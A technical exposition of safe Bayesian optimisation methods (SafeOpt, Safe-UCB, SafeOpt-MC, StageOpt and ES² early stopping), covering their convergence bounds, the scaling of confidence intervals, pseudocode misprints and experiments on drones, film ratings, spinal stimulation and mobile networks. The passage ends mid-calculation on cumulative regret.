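Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt finds a setting close to the reachable optimum. They assume that the seed is safe, that L is a valid Lipschitz constant, and that β is large enough for all the intervals to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, with at least that probability, every trial is safe, and the setting x̂ is within ε of the reachable optimum from the first trial t that satisfies

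t / (β²γ) ≥ C(|R| + 1) / ε², where C = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²)

|R| is the number of settings in the reachable set for perfect knowledge of the function (ε = 0), σ is the noise level, and β and γ take their values at trial t. (Sui and colleagues write β instead of β², because their β is the square of the multiplier.) The count uses ε = 0 because, with favourable readings, the algorithm can certify some settings that the reachable set for positive ε leaves out, and the proof has to allow for them.

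Berkenkamp and colleagues give a full proof for their version with several safety functions. It follows the original one, and has four steps.

**Information limits the widths.** Let v be the variance σ²(x) at the chosen setting just before a trial there. The trial yields ½ log(1 + v/σ²) of information. If v is at most 1, this logarithm is at least v·log(1 + σ⁻²), because the logarithm is concave. The squared width is at most 4β²v, so it is at most Cβ² times the information from the trial. The total information cannot exceed γ, and therefore

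w₁² + w₂² + … + wₜ² ≤ Cβ²γ

where each w is the width at the setting tried. The 8 in C comes from the 4 in the squared width and the ½ in the information.

**The widths fall while S stays the same.** Within such a stage, M ∪ G can only lose members and their intervals can only narrow. The width at the chosen setting therefore never rises from one trial to the next. After n trials in a stage, the latest width is the smallest of n, so

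w ≤ √(Cβ²γ / n)

With enough trials, the interval at the chosen setting narrows to a width of ε. Since SafeOpt always picks the setting with the widest interval, every other interval in M ∪ G is then at most ε wide too. This would not follow if the rule picked any other setting, because a narrow interval there would not limit the width of the others.

Once every interval in M ∪ G is at most ε wide, S grows if any reachable setting is still missing from it, because the Lipschitz rule can certify a new setting. If S doesn't grow, it already contains the whole reachable set for accuracy ε. The search can then stop, because the chain of inequalities for M shows that x̂ is within ε of the best setting in that set.

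Each expansion adds at least one setting to S, and S can never extend beyond the reachable set R, so at most |R| stages end in growth. One final stage is needed to finish locating the maximum. Multiplying the length of one stage by |R| + 1 gives the theorem's bound.

With several functions, each trial returns several measurements, so Berkenkamp and colleagues use γ for all of them together. For the arm, γ is the information capacity of 2t measurements instead of t. The rest of the bound has the same form.

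### How loose the bound is

The accuracy ε appears squared, so halving it quadruples the right-hand side. The factor β² reflects how conservative the intervals are, and γ reflects how much there is to learn about the function. The constant C is 11.5 at a noise level of 1 and 1.73 at 0.1. Lower noise helps less than this drop in C suggests, because more precise measurements carry more information, which increases γ.

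If the arm has 1,000 reachable pairs of gains, with σ = 0.1, ε = 0.1, β = 5 and γ = 20, the theorem allows about 87,000 trials for each stage and 87 million altogether. These figures understate the bound, since β and γ would both be larger after that many trials.

A cruder argument gives a much lower bound on the number of trials. After n trials at the same pair of gains, σ(x) is at most σ/√n, so the interval there is at most 2βσ/√n wide. With these values of β and σ, the width is at most 0.1 after 100 trials. SafeOpt always picks the pair in M ∪ G with the widest interval, so while any of those intervals is wider than 0.1, it picks a pair that has had fewer than 100 trials. Over 1,000 pairs, this makes at most 100,000 such trials, and the search needs only a few more each time S grows. Trying every reachable pair 100 times would give a similar guarantee. The theorem therefore shows that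 SafeOpt converges, but it is no evidence that choosing from M ∪ G saves trials. Support for that claim comes from the reasoning behind the two lists and from experiments.

#### Why the size of the grid matters

The bound depends on the number of reachable settings, |R|, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which each stage adds a single setting and then has to start again. Halving the grid spacing for two gains roughly quadruples |R|, and the bound gets worse by at least the same factor.

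The machine is the same on either grid, and real expansions usually add many settings at once. After the arm's first run, the Lipschitz rule certifies a circle containing nearly 300 pairs of gains on a grid with 0.05 spacing, and about 1,160 with 0.025 spacing. One trial certified them all in both cases, but the proof counts a separate stage for each pair. Each trial also gives the GP information about neighbouring settings, so the extra settings on a finer grid don't each need their own trials.

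A finer grid can even help, because the search can take smaller steps where the clearance is low. Its main drawback is the extra computation, since the program has to classify more settings before every trial.

A search that also uses GP lower bounds to certify settings as safe has a weaker bound, in which |D|, the number of settings in the whole grid, replaces |R| + 1. On a 50 × 50 grid, |D| is 2,500 even if the search can reach only a few of those settings. Such a search may still expand the safe set faster in practice.

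#### Whether the condition can always be met

The theorem is only useful if t eventually outgrows β²γ. Under the formula of Chowdhury and Gopalan, β contains √γ, so β²γ grows roughly as γ². For two gains and a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, the upper bound on γ from Srinivas and colleagues allows γ² to grow at about t^1.1, which is faster than t, so based on that bound alone, the condition might never hold.

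The finite grid solves this problem. Sui and colleagues point out that γ is at most about |D| log(1 + t|D|/σ²), which grows only logarithmically with t, so the required number of trials is finite, though it may be enormous.

Other choices of β can still grow too fast. Tokmak and colleagues say that convergence in finite time requires β to grow no faster than √t. Their own β includes the length of a vector containing a noise bound for every trial so far. If those bounds stay about the same size, the length grows as √t, the fastest rate the condition allows.

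### Why Safe-UCB gets stuck

Safe-UCB always picks a setting in M, because it picks the one with the highest upper bound on f in S, and that bound is at least as high as every lower bound in S. So it can expand the safe set when it picks a potential maximiser that is also an expander, but it never picks an expander outside M.

In the seven-point example, suppose the true values are 1.55 at point 3, 1.2 at point 5 and 1.65 at point 6, which are consistent with the intervals and with L = 1. SafeOpt would try point 5, several times if necessary, until its lower bound reached 1.0 and certified point 6 as safe. Safe-UCB cannot pick point 5, because its upper bound of 1.4 is below point 3's lower bound of 1.5. It settles on point 3 and misses the better value at point 6, unless trials at points 3 and 4 raise the lower bound at point 5 to 1.0.

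Sui and colleagues define Safe-UCB with the latest GP interval, without intersecting it with earlier ones, so if β keeps rising, the upper bound at an untried setting can rise with it and eventually overtake the rest. If the mean and standard deviation at point 5 stayed the same, β would have to grow by more than a quarter for point 5 to overtake a well-measured point 3 at 1.55. This may take a very long time if β grows only logarithmically, and it never happens if β is fixed at 2.

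The gap to overcome can be much larger when safety is a separate function from performance. On the arm, for example, controller gains worth trying for their clearance may track very badly.

Any acquisition rule is safe if it may choose only from S, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest that the resulting lack of exploration may not matter in practice. Safe-UCB also avoids computing G. *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) presents a safe variant of GP-UCB that does have a performance guarantee, for objectives and constraints drawn from GPs. This variant expands the safe set in one go rather than relying on the UCB rule to expand it along the way.

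### The 2015 experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB and with unrestricted GP-UCB on three problems, one artificial and two using real data.

#### Random functions

They drew 100 functions from a GP with a squared exponential kernel on the unit square, divided into a 50 × 50 grid. For each function they chose 100 random safe seeds, and from each seed they ran both safe algorithms for 100 trials, for a total of 10,000 runs per algorithm. They estimated the Lipschitz constant from the gradients of several functions drawn from the same GP.

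Sui and colleagues measured regret, here the gap between the reachable optimum and the best value tried so far. SafeOpt had lower regret on average because Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck. They don't say in how many runs this happened, so the average could reflect a few bad failures or many small ones.

The functions came from the same GP that the algorithms used as their model. Sui and colleagues chose this to check the theory when its assumptions hold, but an engineer's kernel will rarely match the machine so well.

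#### Film ratings

The second problem used the MovieLens-100k dataset, which contains ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. Sui and colleagues used part of the data to describe each film by 20 numerical features and to fit a normal distribution to the users' tastes. For a new user, this gave a GP with a linear kernel over the films. Each algorithm could recommend only films that the user had rated, and received the recorded rating as its reading. Each run lasted 300 trials.

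All three algorithms soon reached zero regret. Ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so several films can share the top value. In the *Return of the Jedi* example, the search started from a top rating. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB both recommended *The Empire Strikes Back* first. SafeOpt then recommended *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, while Safe-UCB recommended *Star Wars*, *Star Trek* and *Raiders of the Lost Ark*.

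Regret was no use for comparing the rules, so Sui and colleagues measured how much of the reachable set each one explored before its first unsafe recommendation. GP-UCB broke the constraint much sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB. SafeOpt reached a slightly larger set of films than Safe-UCB, as expected for a rule that considers expanders. When they let the runs continue after unsafe recommendations, GP-UCB almost always covered the whole reachable set, but with a lower average rating.

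SafeOpt made very few unsafe recommendations in this test. In a later test by King's College London on a similar film recommendation task, SafeOpt did not meet the safety requirement, whereas a rival method controlled the fraction of unsafe films. In another King's College test, SafeOpt reached the target reliability only when the observation noise was large enough. These results do not contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee if the intervals are too narrow. They show that the 2015 result depends on the model and its settings as well as on the selection rule.

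#### Spinal stimulation

The third problem came from research on rats with spinal cord injuries. Electrodes stimulate the spinal cord to produce as much activity as possible in the lower-limb muscles. Bad electrode configurations can be painful and set back rehabilitation, so the response has to stay above a threshold. Each configuration is a point in four dimensions, which give the positions of the cathode and the anode. Sui and colleagues fitted a squared exponential kernel, with a separate length scale for each dimension, to data from 351 stimulations in 126 configurations.

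GP-UCB again soon made unsafe choices. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB both safely explored a large part of the reachable set, and their average responses were "very close to each other". This average covers every configuration tried, including those tried only to expand the safe set, so it should if anything favour Safe-UCB, which does not choose configurations for that purpose.

The experiment was unlikely to show much difference between the two safe rules. The runs lasted up to 300 trials, more than twice the number of distinct configurations in the data, so even an inefficient rule could cover most of the reachable configurations. The order of the trials matters much more on a real machine, where the engineer may be able to run only 30 trials on a grid of thousands of settings.

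In these experiments, SafeOpt therefore outperformed Safe-UCB mainly on the random functions. On the real data, both rules were far safer than GP-UCB, but neither was clearly better than the other.

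## Weighing uncertainty when objective and constraints differ in scale

SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints") is Berkenkamp and colleagues' version of SafeOpt with separate safety functions. It ranks each setting by its widest confidence interval across the objective and safety functions, so the units of measurement can change which setting it tries next.

SafeOpt-MC treats the objective and the constraints as one function with an extra input, an index that selects among them. Each trial returns one reading for every index. With the simplest kernel, the functions are unrelated, so this is equivalent to fitting a separate GP to each. The kernel can also include a shared component, so that a reading of the arm's tracking error would also narrow the interval for its clearance.

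### How the largest numbers decide the choice

Suppose the engineer records the arm's tracking error in encoder counts, and the objective has a prior standard deviation of 100. The clearance has a prior standard deviation of 1, as before. Setting A is a potential maximiser and setting B is an expander:

| Setting | Width for f | Width for g | Score without scaling | Score after dividing by the prior standard deviations |
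|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (maximiser) | 20 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 |
| B (expander) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 | 1.8 |

Without scaling, SafeOpt-MC tries A, even though the objective there is already known quite well. Its interval width of 20 is a twentieth of the width at an untried setting (400 with β = 2). The clearance at B is much less certain, with an interval almost half as wide as it was before any trials. Dividing each width by the prior standard deviation of its function makes SafeOpt-MC try B instead.

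If the noise in each function is a tenth of its prior standard deviation, the interval for f at A needs about 60 more trials to shrink from 20 to 5, and the search does not try B until then. This assumes that A remains a potential maximiser and that the trials there reveal nothing about B. Even then, the search chooses B because of its interval for tracking error, which is irrelevant to expansion, and the useful clearance reading is a by-product. With scaling, the search tries B straight away and turns to A after at most four trials.

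The choice of scale therefore weights expansion against optimisation, and only the ratio of the two divisors matters. In this example, SafeOpt-MC picks B if the divisor for f is more than 11.1 times the divisor for g, and A if it is less. This weighting does not appear in the definitions of M and G, so an engineer who switches from encoder counts to degrees changes it without noticing.

The weight is also crude, because the rule considers every interval at every candidate. It can choose a potential maximiser because its clearance is uncertain, even when that clearance doesn't affect whether it is the best setting. The convergence argument in the previous section requires narrow intervals only for f in M and for g in G. A search could score candidates in M by the width for f alone and those in G by the width for g alone, but it would still need a common scale to compare the two.

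### Setting the scale before the run

Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest either rescaling the data or dividing the widths by the "prior variances" of the kernels. The divisor should be the prior standard deviation instead. A width has the same units as the function, while a variance has those units squared, so dividing by the variance leaves the choice dependent on the units.

At an untried setting, for example, the widths are 400 for f and 4 for g. Dividing by the variances gives scores of 0.04 and 4, so the constraint's score is a hundred times the objective's. If the engineer then expresses the tracking error in units a thousand times larger, the objective's width becomes 0.4 and its variance 0.01. Its score is then 40, ten times the constraint's. Dividing by the standard deviations instead gives 4 for both functions, whichever units are used.

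The documentation for the Python package SafeOpt also gives the maximal variance of each kernel as the scaling to use, though it recommends "auto" for most kernels. An engineer who fills in the list by hand should enter standard deviations instead. A separate threshold stops the package from trying to expand from settings whose intervals are already narrow. PyPI's *Safe Bayesian optimization* page gives the noise standard deviation as a typical value. The scaling doesn't apply to this threshold, so it has to be in each function's own units.

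Berkenkamp and colleagues advise against refitting the kernel during a run, because the search uses the kernel to choose its data, and confidence intervals from a refitted kernel may no longer contain the true function. Prior standard deviations therefore have to come from knowledge of the machine. In one experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues expected to improve on the seed by about 20%, so they set the prior standard deviation of the objective to 20% of the seed's cost.

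Treating the functions equally relative to the prior is a sensible default, but an engineer who needs one function more accurately than the other can instead divide each width by the accuracy required. If tracking error matters to within 10 counts and clearance to within 0.05, A scores 4 and B scores 36. The search can stop when every score in M ∪ G is below 1, since each interval is then narrower than its tolerance. Without scaling, SafeOpt-MC aims for the same ε in every function, and an ε of 1 would be very precise for the tracking error but almost useless for the clearance.

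Scaling the widths in this way cannot make a trial unsafe, because S, M and G don't depend on it. Rescaling the data is riskier, because the engineer must also rescale the threshold h, the noise level, the Lipschitz constant and the prior standard deviation, and a mistake in any of these can change which points the search certifies as safe. With either method, the scale should stay fixed throughout the run. The proof of convergence relies on the winning score never rising while S stays the same, and a change of scale could raise it.

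The prior standard deviations also affect β. SafeOpt-MC uses a single bound B on the joint norm of all the functions. A bump of height 150 has norm 1.5 under a kernel with a prior standard deviation of 100, but norm 150 under a kernel with a prior standard deviation of 1. An engineer who fitted the second kernel to raw encoder counts would need a β above 150. The clearance intervals share this β, so they would be far too wide to certify anything.

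### Expanders under several constraints

The earlier definition of an expander covers a single safety function. With several, SafeOpt-MC counts a new setting x' if it could be certified from x under at least one constraint, while StageOpt, the 2018 algorithm by Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, requires this for every constraint.

The difference matters when separate settings hold the evidence for separate constraints. Suppose the arm's motor must also stay below a temperature limit, and the temperature margin is a second safety function. Both functions have L = 1 and a threshold of 0, and an uncertified setting x' lies at distance 1 from two certified settings, P and Q:

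| Setting | Upper bound on clearance | Upper bound on temperature margin | Could certify x' for |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.3 | 0.6 | clearance |
| Q | 0.7 | 1.4 | temperature |

Under SafeOpt-MC both P and Q are expanders, but under the stricter test x' qualifies neither of them. If the true clearance at P is 1.2 and the true temperature margin at Q is 1.3, however, enough trials at the two settings would certify x', because the rule for enlarging S allows a different certified setting to show that each constraint holds. The "any" test matches that rule, and the proof by Berkenkamp and colleagues uses the test to show that every setting needed for an expansion is in G.

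The "any" test can waste trials, though. If no certified setting could ever guarantee a safe temperature at x', the Lipschitz rule cannot add x' to S. P still counts as an expander, so the search may measure the clearance at P repeatedly for no gain. An intermediate test would require that, for each constraint, some certified setting could guarantee that x' satisfies it, but the setting could differ between constraints.

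The hypothetical-measurement test makes the problem less severe. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* describes expanders as settings that would enlarge the safe set if the search added them to the GPs of the safety functions. This is a form of the "all" test, because a new setting must satisfy every constraint to enter the safe set. However, the GPs also include the readings from every earlier trial, so one candidate does not have to supply all the evidence.

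#### An error in the pseudocode

In their paper's text, Berkenkamp and colleagues define G as the safe settings whose count of certifiable new settings is greater than 0, but their pseudocode has "≥ 0". A count is never negative, so a program that followed the pseudocode literally would make every safe setting an expander. M ∪ G would then equal S, and the search would always try the most uncertain safe setting, which is the rule they designed G to avoid. In the seven-point example, it would try point 2 instead of point 5.

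This is clearly a misprint, since the pseudocode in Berkenkamp and colleagues' first quadrotor paper has "> 0". But the misprint remains in the 2021 journal version of the later paper. The error is hard to spot from a program's results, because all the trials are as safe as before and the program still converges. The only symptom is that it needs more trials than it should. A quick check is to count the settings in G after each trial. Late in a run, some safe settings should usually be outside G.

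Berkenkamp and colleagues also changed the inequality inside the count from ">" to "≥" in the journal version. That matters only for exact ties.

### The quadrotor experiments

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 and measured its motion with an overhead camera system. The first task was the one-metre sideways move from the previous section. The two gains ranged from −0.6 to 0.1, including positive values that were certain to cause a crash, and the seed was the poorly performing pair (−0.4, −0.4). They used a Matérn kernel with ν = 1.5 and a length scale of 0.05 for each gain, so the domain was 14 length scales wide in each direction. They set the safety threshold slightly below the seed's performance, because a threshold equal to it would have left no margin for certifying neighbouring gains as safe.

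All 30 trials were safe. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where the GP was most uncertain and the controller was unstable.

Both papers give the GP's prior and noise standard deviations as 5% and 10% of the seed's performance, but they define that performance differently, which matters for anyone repeating the run. In the first paper it is the total cost of the manoeuvre, and in the later one it is the difference between that cost and the threshold, a value twenty times smaller.

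This task could not test how SafeOpt-MC weighs different functions, because performance was also the safety function. The second task showed why that arrangement can fail. The drone made the same move using a nonlinear controller with two parameters, a time constant and a damping ratio. The objective depended only on the average position error. With performance as the only constraint, the search certified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe, compared with 0.9 at the seed. Such aggressive controllers amplify measurement noise. The drone crashed badly, and the researchers stopped the run.

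In the first task, the cost function had included control effort, which penalised high gains before they became dangerous, whereas the position error did not. The journal version adds that a crash makes performance drop abruptly, which breaks the GP's smoothness assumption. No acquisition rule would have corrected this, because the search was using the wrong function to certify settings as safe.

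The researchers then limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second and used the margin below that limit as a second safety function. The search now stopped before breaking the constraints. It found better performance at higher damping ratios, which allowed slightly smaller time constants without violent rotation.

Scaling by the prior alone can give a constraint like this one too little weight. Its prior standard deviation was 0.25 and its noise level was 0.1, but the manoeuvre needed about 0.4 radians per second, so the margin was usually below 0.1. With β = 2 and a true margin of 0.1, a setting would typically need about five readings at or very near it before its lower bound reached zero. An interval as wide as the prior standard deviation would look modest next to the prior but be far too wide to establish safety. Dividing by a tolerance based on the expected margin would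 give this constraint more weight.

In a third task, the drone flew a circle of 1-metre radius at 1 metre per second, under limits on the position error and the angular velocity about two axes. The search again tried only safe parameters. The researchers then treated the speed as a context, a given input that the search does not optimise, and reused the data from the slow circle to find safe parameters at higher speeds. They reached 1.8 metres per second before the position error hit its limit, and the best controllers became less aggressive as the speed rose.

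These tasks show that SafeOpt-MC can handle several constraints on a real machine when the constraints represent the actual danger. Berkenkamp and colleagues did not compare runs with and without scaling, so the argument for scaling depends on the arithmetic above.

### Tuning mobile networks

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, from Ericsson Research, applied SafeOpt-MC's selection rule to simulated mobile networks in 2026. The researchers tuned either an antenna's tilt or its beam width. For tilt, the objective was the average data rate per user, and the constraint was the number of users with an acceptable signal. A data rate in bits per second is far larger than a count of at most 1,000 users, so the raw confidence-interval widths would have heavily favoured the objective.

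They avoided this by rescaling every function to run from 0 to 1. The GPs for the objective and the constraint had the same prior variance, so their intervals started with equal widths. The rescaling required the true minimum and maximum of each function, which they could get from the simulator. An operator tuning a live network would have to estimate these values from past measurements or similar antennas, and errors in the estimates would shift the weight between expansion and optimisation.

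The CoSBO algorithm adds data from another antenna before the search begins. To tune the tilt, it picks the antenna whose response to changes in beam width correlates best with that of the antenna being tuned. It then copies ten data points on tilt from that antenna into the GPs, treating them as less certain than direct measurements, and runs SafeOpt-MC as usual.

The researchers tested this on 15 simulated networks, made from five maps and three levels of traffic, with ten starting points each and 60 trials per run. For tilt, CoSBO reached the best value about seven trials earlier than SafeOpt-MC. That could save a week on a live network, where one trial often takes a day. For beam width, CoSBO was slightly ahead on average in the early trials, but their results overlapped considerably. When they deliberately copied data from the least similar antennas, CoSBO did about as well as SafeOpt-MC.

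The faster start comes from the extra data, since both methods choose their trials by the same rule. The copied data can also show that settings are safe when the antenna's own trials could not. In one example, the copied data produced three separate safe regions, and the search explored all of them. A search that relies only on its own safe trials and a Lipschitz constant cannot cross an unsafe gap. However, safety then depends on how closely the two antennas resemble each other, and a high correlation for beam width does not guarantee similar behaviour for tilt. The researchers report how quickly each method found good settings, but not how many trials broke the coverage constraint.

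## Expanding the safe set first and optimising afterwards

SafeOpt-MC chooses between potential maximisers and expanders at every trial, so it has to compare interval widths for tracking error with interval widths for clearance. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2018, avoids this comparison by first using trials only to enlarge the safe set and then searching for the best setting inside it.

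### The two stages

The first stage updates the intervals and the safe set as SafeOpt does. It then tries the expander with the widest safety interval:

next x = the setting in G that maximises w_g(x)

The first stage ends when every expander has a safety interval narrower than ε. The second stage runs GP-UCB on the objective, restricted to the safe set S. This is the Safe-UCB rule, but it starts from a safe set that the first stage has enlarged.

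In the seven-point example, StageOpt and SafeOpt both start at point 5. After an unclear reading there, SafeOpt could move to point 1 or point 4, but StageOpt must move to point 1 because point 4 is not an expander. Once a trial has lowered point 1's upper bound, point 1 leaves G and StageOpt returns to point 5. It stays there until point 6 is certified, point 5 stops being an expander, or point 5's interval is narrower than ε. It compares points 3 and 4 only after that.

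Sui and colleagues' pseudocode in the conference proceedings swaps the two selection rules in StageOpt's first loop, so anyone programming the algorithm should follow the paper's text instead. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would run GP-UCB inside S for as long as the expanders were uncertain, which amounts to Safe-UCB and can get stuck. Another version of the paper has the main algorithm right but contains the same error in an appendix.

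### What the two theorems guarantee

StageOpt's theorem for the first stage makes the same assumptions as SafeOpt's convergence theorem. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and S contains the whole reachable set for accuracy ε once the number of trials t meets the same condition as in SafeOpt's theorem. Only γ differs, because it covers measurements of the safety functions alone (t of them for the arm, instead of 2t). StageOpt's bound for expansion alone is therefore about as large as SafeOpt's bound for the whole search, so the theory gives little reason to expect StageOpt to be faster.

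The proof has a gap when there are several safety functions, because StageOpt's stricter test for expanders can exclude the points needed to certify a reachable setting, such as x' in the previous section's example. If x' were the only setting left to certify, the first stage would end immediately without adding it to the safe set.

The other theorem concerns the objective. If GP-UCB makes Y trials inside S, where

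Y ≥ 32β²γ / ζ²

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of them is within ζ of the best value in the set. (This is a shorter form of the condition that Sui and colleagues give, with β and γ now referring to f.) The proof starts from the fact that GP-UCB picks the highest upper bound in S, which is at least as high as the best true value. The loss in any trial is therefore at most the width of the interval at the chosen setting. Those widths must shrink on average, because γ limits the total information. Once their average is below ζ, at least one trial has lost no more than ζ.

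The theorem does not identify that trial, and with noisy readings the engineer may not recognise it. It is enough to return the setting with the highest lower bound, as SafeOpt does, because the trial with the narrowest interval has a lower bound within ζ of its upper bound, and that upper bound is at least as high as the best value in S.

For the arm, with β = 5, γ = 20 and ζ = 0.1, the bound is 1.6 million trials for optimisation and about 87 million for expansion. The optimisation bound is much lower because that stage never has to restart after the safe set grows, but neither bound is useful for planning a run.

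### What the separation gains

StageOpt never compares interval widths for f with interval widths for g. In the previous section's example with settings A and B, it would try the expander B first, whatever the units of tracking error. This removes the scaling problem only if there is a single safety function. If the arm also had a temperature limit, the first stage would choose the widest interval across clearance and temperature, and the engineer would still have to put them on a common scale.

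The second stage can use any optimiser that stays within S. Besides GP-UCB, Sui and colleagues tried two other standard rules: expected improvement, which scores a setting by the expected size of its improvement over the best result so far, and probability of improvement, which scores it by the chance of any improvement. They saw similar behaviour with all three, though their theorem covers only GP-UCB.

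StageOpt's second stage can work without numerical readings of the objective. For example, a patient may be unable to score a treatment but able to say which of two felt more effective, and the second stage can then use an algorithm designed for such comparisons. The safety functions still need numerical readings because the certificates depend on them.

The first stage also doesn't have to measure the objective. In a clinical trial, the physician could begin by asking only whether each stimulation is comfortable. This saves effort when the objective takes a lot of work to measure, but not on the arm, where a single run gives both tracking error and clearance. If the engineer records both, the first stage also provides data on the objective, f. Otherwise, GP-UCB starts the second stage with no data on it.

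### When to switch

The theorem covers only the ε test, in which the search switches to optimisation once every expander's interval is narrower than ε. Without a positive ε, the expansion stage might go on almost indefinitely. For example, with a grid spacing of 0.05 and L = 2, a setting at the edge of S certifies its neighbour as safe when its lower bound on clearance reaches 0.1, and can no longer do so once its upper bound is below 0.1. If the true clearance is almost exactly 0.1, neither happens for a very long time.

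The test can also require 100 trials for a single setting, as calculated earlier, so an engineer with 30 trials in total is unlikely to reach the second stage this way.

A fixed budget for the first stage is simpler, but the engineer has to guess its size, and it doesn't adapt to how the expansion is going.

In their simulations, Sui and colleagues switched to optimising when S had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. This plateau rule can end expansion while S is still growing slowly. If the true clearance at an expander is 0.1 above the level needed to certify its neighbour, the lower bound typically takes about (βσ/0.1)² trials there to reach that level. With σ = 0.1, that is 4 trials for β = 2 but 25 for β = 5, so a plateau of 10 trials would be too short in the second case. The engineer should wait longer when β is larger or the readings are noisier.

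If the search switches to optimising too late, it wastes trials on edges that don't matter. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes how a pure expansion rule keeps sampling the border after S has stopped growing, and turns to the interior only once the uncertainty at the border is very low. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises SafeOpt for expanding in every direction, including directions already known to be poor. The criticism applies even more to StageOpt, whose first stage ignores f. Even if heavier damping always made the arm track worse, the first stage would explore the safe limit on damping as carefully as any other limit.

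If the algorithm switches to optimising too early, the reachable optimum may still be outside S. The second stage can then get stuck at a worse value however many trials remain, as Safe-UCB does. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* notes that a rule aimed at the optimum expands the set only while the optimum might lie near the boundary, and afterwards stays inside for a long time. Sui and colleagues describe further growth in the second stage as possible but unlikely, and their pseudocode doesn't update S during that stage. Switching too late uses up trials.

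### Stopping when nothing outside could be better

The ε test checks whether S could still grow, but the engineer wants to know whether growth could still improve the answer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) proposes a test for this in Markov decision processes, where each action moves an agent to a new state. A planetary rover, for example, can reach a distant spot only by driving through the states in between. Every state has an unknown reward and an unknown safety value. The aim is to maximise total reward, with later rewards counting for less, without ever entering an unsafe state.

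SNO-MDP follows the same two stages as StageOpt. The agent moves through certified states to the most uncertain expander until the safe set is large enough, and then optimises reward. The algorithm certifies a state only if the agent can also reach it and return from it safely.

The early-stopping test, called ES², has three steps:

1. Take every state that might still turn out to be safe, according to the upper bounds on safety.
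2. Give each state outside the certified set its upper bound on reward, and each state inside only its lower bound.
3. Find the best policy for this imaginary problem. If it never leaves the certified set from any state inside, stop expanding.

In the imaginary problem, points outside the safe set are as favourable as the confidence intervals allow. If leaving the safe set still isn't worthwhile, expanding it further cannot help, provided that the intervals contain the true values.

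For a problem without states, such as tuning the arm, the same reasoning gives a simple rule. Expansion can stop when

max l(x) over x in S ≥ max u(x') over every x' outside S that might still be safe

where both bounds are on f. In the seven-point example, point 3 guarantees 1.5 but point 6 might reach 1.7, so the search should keep expanding. The rule needs measurements of f during the first stage, so an engineer who uses it gives up the option of leaving them out.

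ES² is cautious about stopping because it assumes that every state that might be safe will turn out to be safe. A variant called P-ES² weights each move by the probability that the next state is safe, and treats an unsafe move as leading to a dead end with no reward. It tends to stop sooner, but Wachi and Sui have no proof that the resulting policy is near-optimal. Neither test affects safety, because the agent still enters only certified states.

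They tried both on a simulated rover, using real elevation data for a patch of Mars divided into 40 × 30 squares. Slopes steeper than 25° counted as unsafe, and the rewards were randomly generated. The totals below are fractions of the reward available to a rover that knew everything in advance:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Two stages, no early stopping | 0.49 |
| Two stages with ES² | 0.78 |
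| Two stages with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| Earlier method that pursues reward while expanding | 0.59 |
| Earlier method that only expands | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, the two-stage search did worse than the method that combined expansion and optimisation, so on this terrain the switching rule mattered more than separating the stages. However, the score includes reward collected during the search, so it penalises a long first stage more than a comparison of final policies would.

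### How StageOpt compared with SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues compared the two algorithms on random functions over a 25 × 25 grid. They drew 30 combinations of objective and safety functions, chose 10 safe seeds for each, and ran both algorithms for 100 trials from every seed. They did this with one safety function, with three, and with one safety function plus preference feedback on the objective.

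StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. The differences were modest, and in a separate comparison with one safety function the two performed similarly. The plots of the main results leave out the first 40 trials because both algorithms expanded the set in much the same way then. A version of expected improvement with safety constraints did far worse and failed to find the optimum. To match the safety guarantee over a whole run, it could accept only a 0.1% risk at each trial.

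StageOpt's lead may not have come from separating the stages. Sui and colleagues attribute its better choices to GP-UCB, which an algorithm could also use while alternating between expansion and optimisation. They scored each algorithm by the best value it had tried so far, which favours GP-UCB because SafeOpt tries uncertain maximisers rather than the most promising ones. The safety functions also had a tenth of the objective's amplitude, and Sui and colleagues don't say whether they scaled SafeOpt's widths to match. If they didn't, part of StageOpt's lead came from this difference in scale.

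### Ten weeks with one patient

Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to choose spinal cord stimulation for a tetraplegic patient who was trying to regain the ability to grip. Over 10 weeks they ran 564 trials with a 32-channel electrode. They used the preference-based version of StageOpt to choose the electrode pattern, and searched exhaustively through a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes for each pattern.

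The physicians were confident that the search had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, more than half of the total. A curve fitted to the results rose above the physicians' best choice after about 400 trials. None of the patterns tried was unsafe.

The study shows that StageOpt can run for weeks on a person, with real constraints and subjective feedback. Its 564 trials without an unsafe pattern are encouraging but limited evidence of safety. If the trials were independent and equally risky, that record would still be compatible with a risk of about 0.5% per trial.

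The study cannot show that StageOpt caused the improvement, because the patient practised gripping for 10 weeks and may have recovered some function under any stimulation. The researchers acknowledge that StageOpt assumes the response to a given pattern stays the same throughout. Results should improve late in the run whether the second stage works or the patient gets better with practice, so the timing doesn't separate the two explanations. Retesting the physicians' best pattern at the end, in random order with StageOpt's, would have helped. It still would not have shown whether StageOpt was better than SafeOpt, or than physicians given another 564 trials.

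### When every trial counts

For the arm, only the final pair of gains matters, so a run with poor tracking costs nothing beyond the run itself. For a patient, every trial is also a treatment. The usual measure in such cases is cumulative regret, the sum over all trials of the gap between the best safe value and the value at the setting tried:

R_T = Σ (f(x*) − f(xₜ)), for t = 1 to T

A small calculation shows how this changes the value of expansion. Suppose expansion takes n trials, each worse by c than the best setting known so far, and then improves the best available value by Δ for the remaining T − n trials. It pays off only if

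Δ(T − n) > cn

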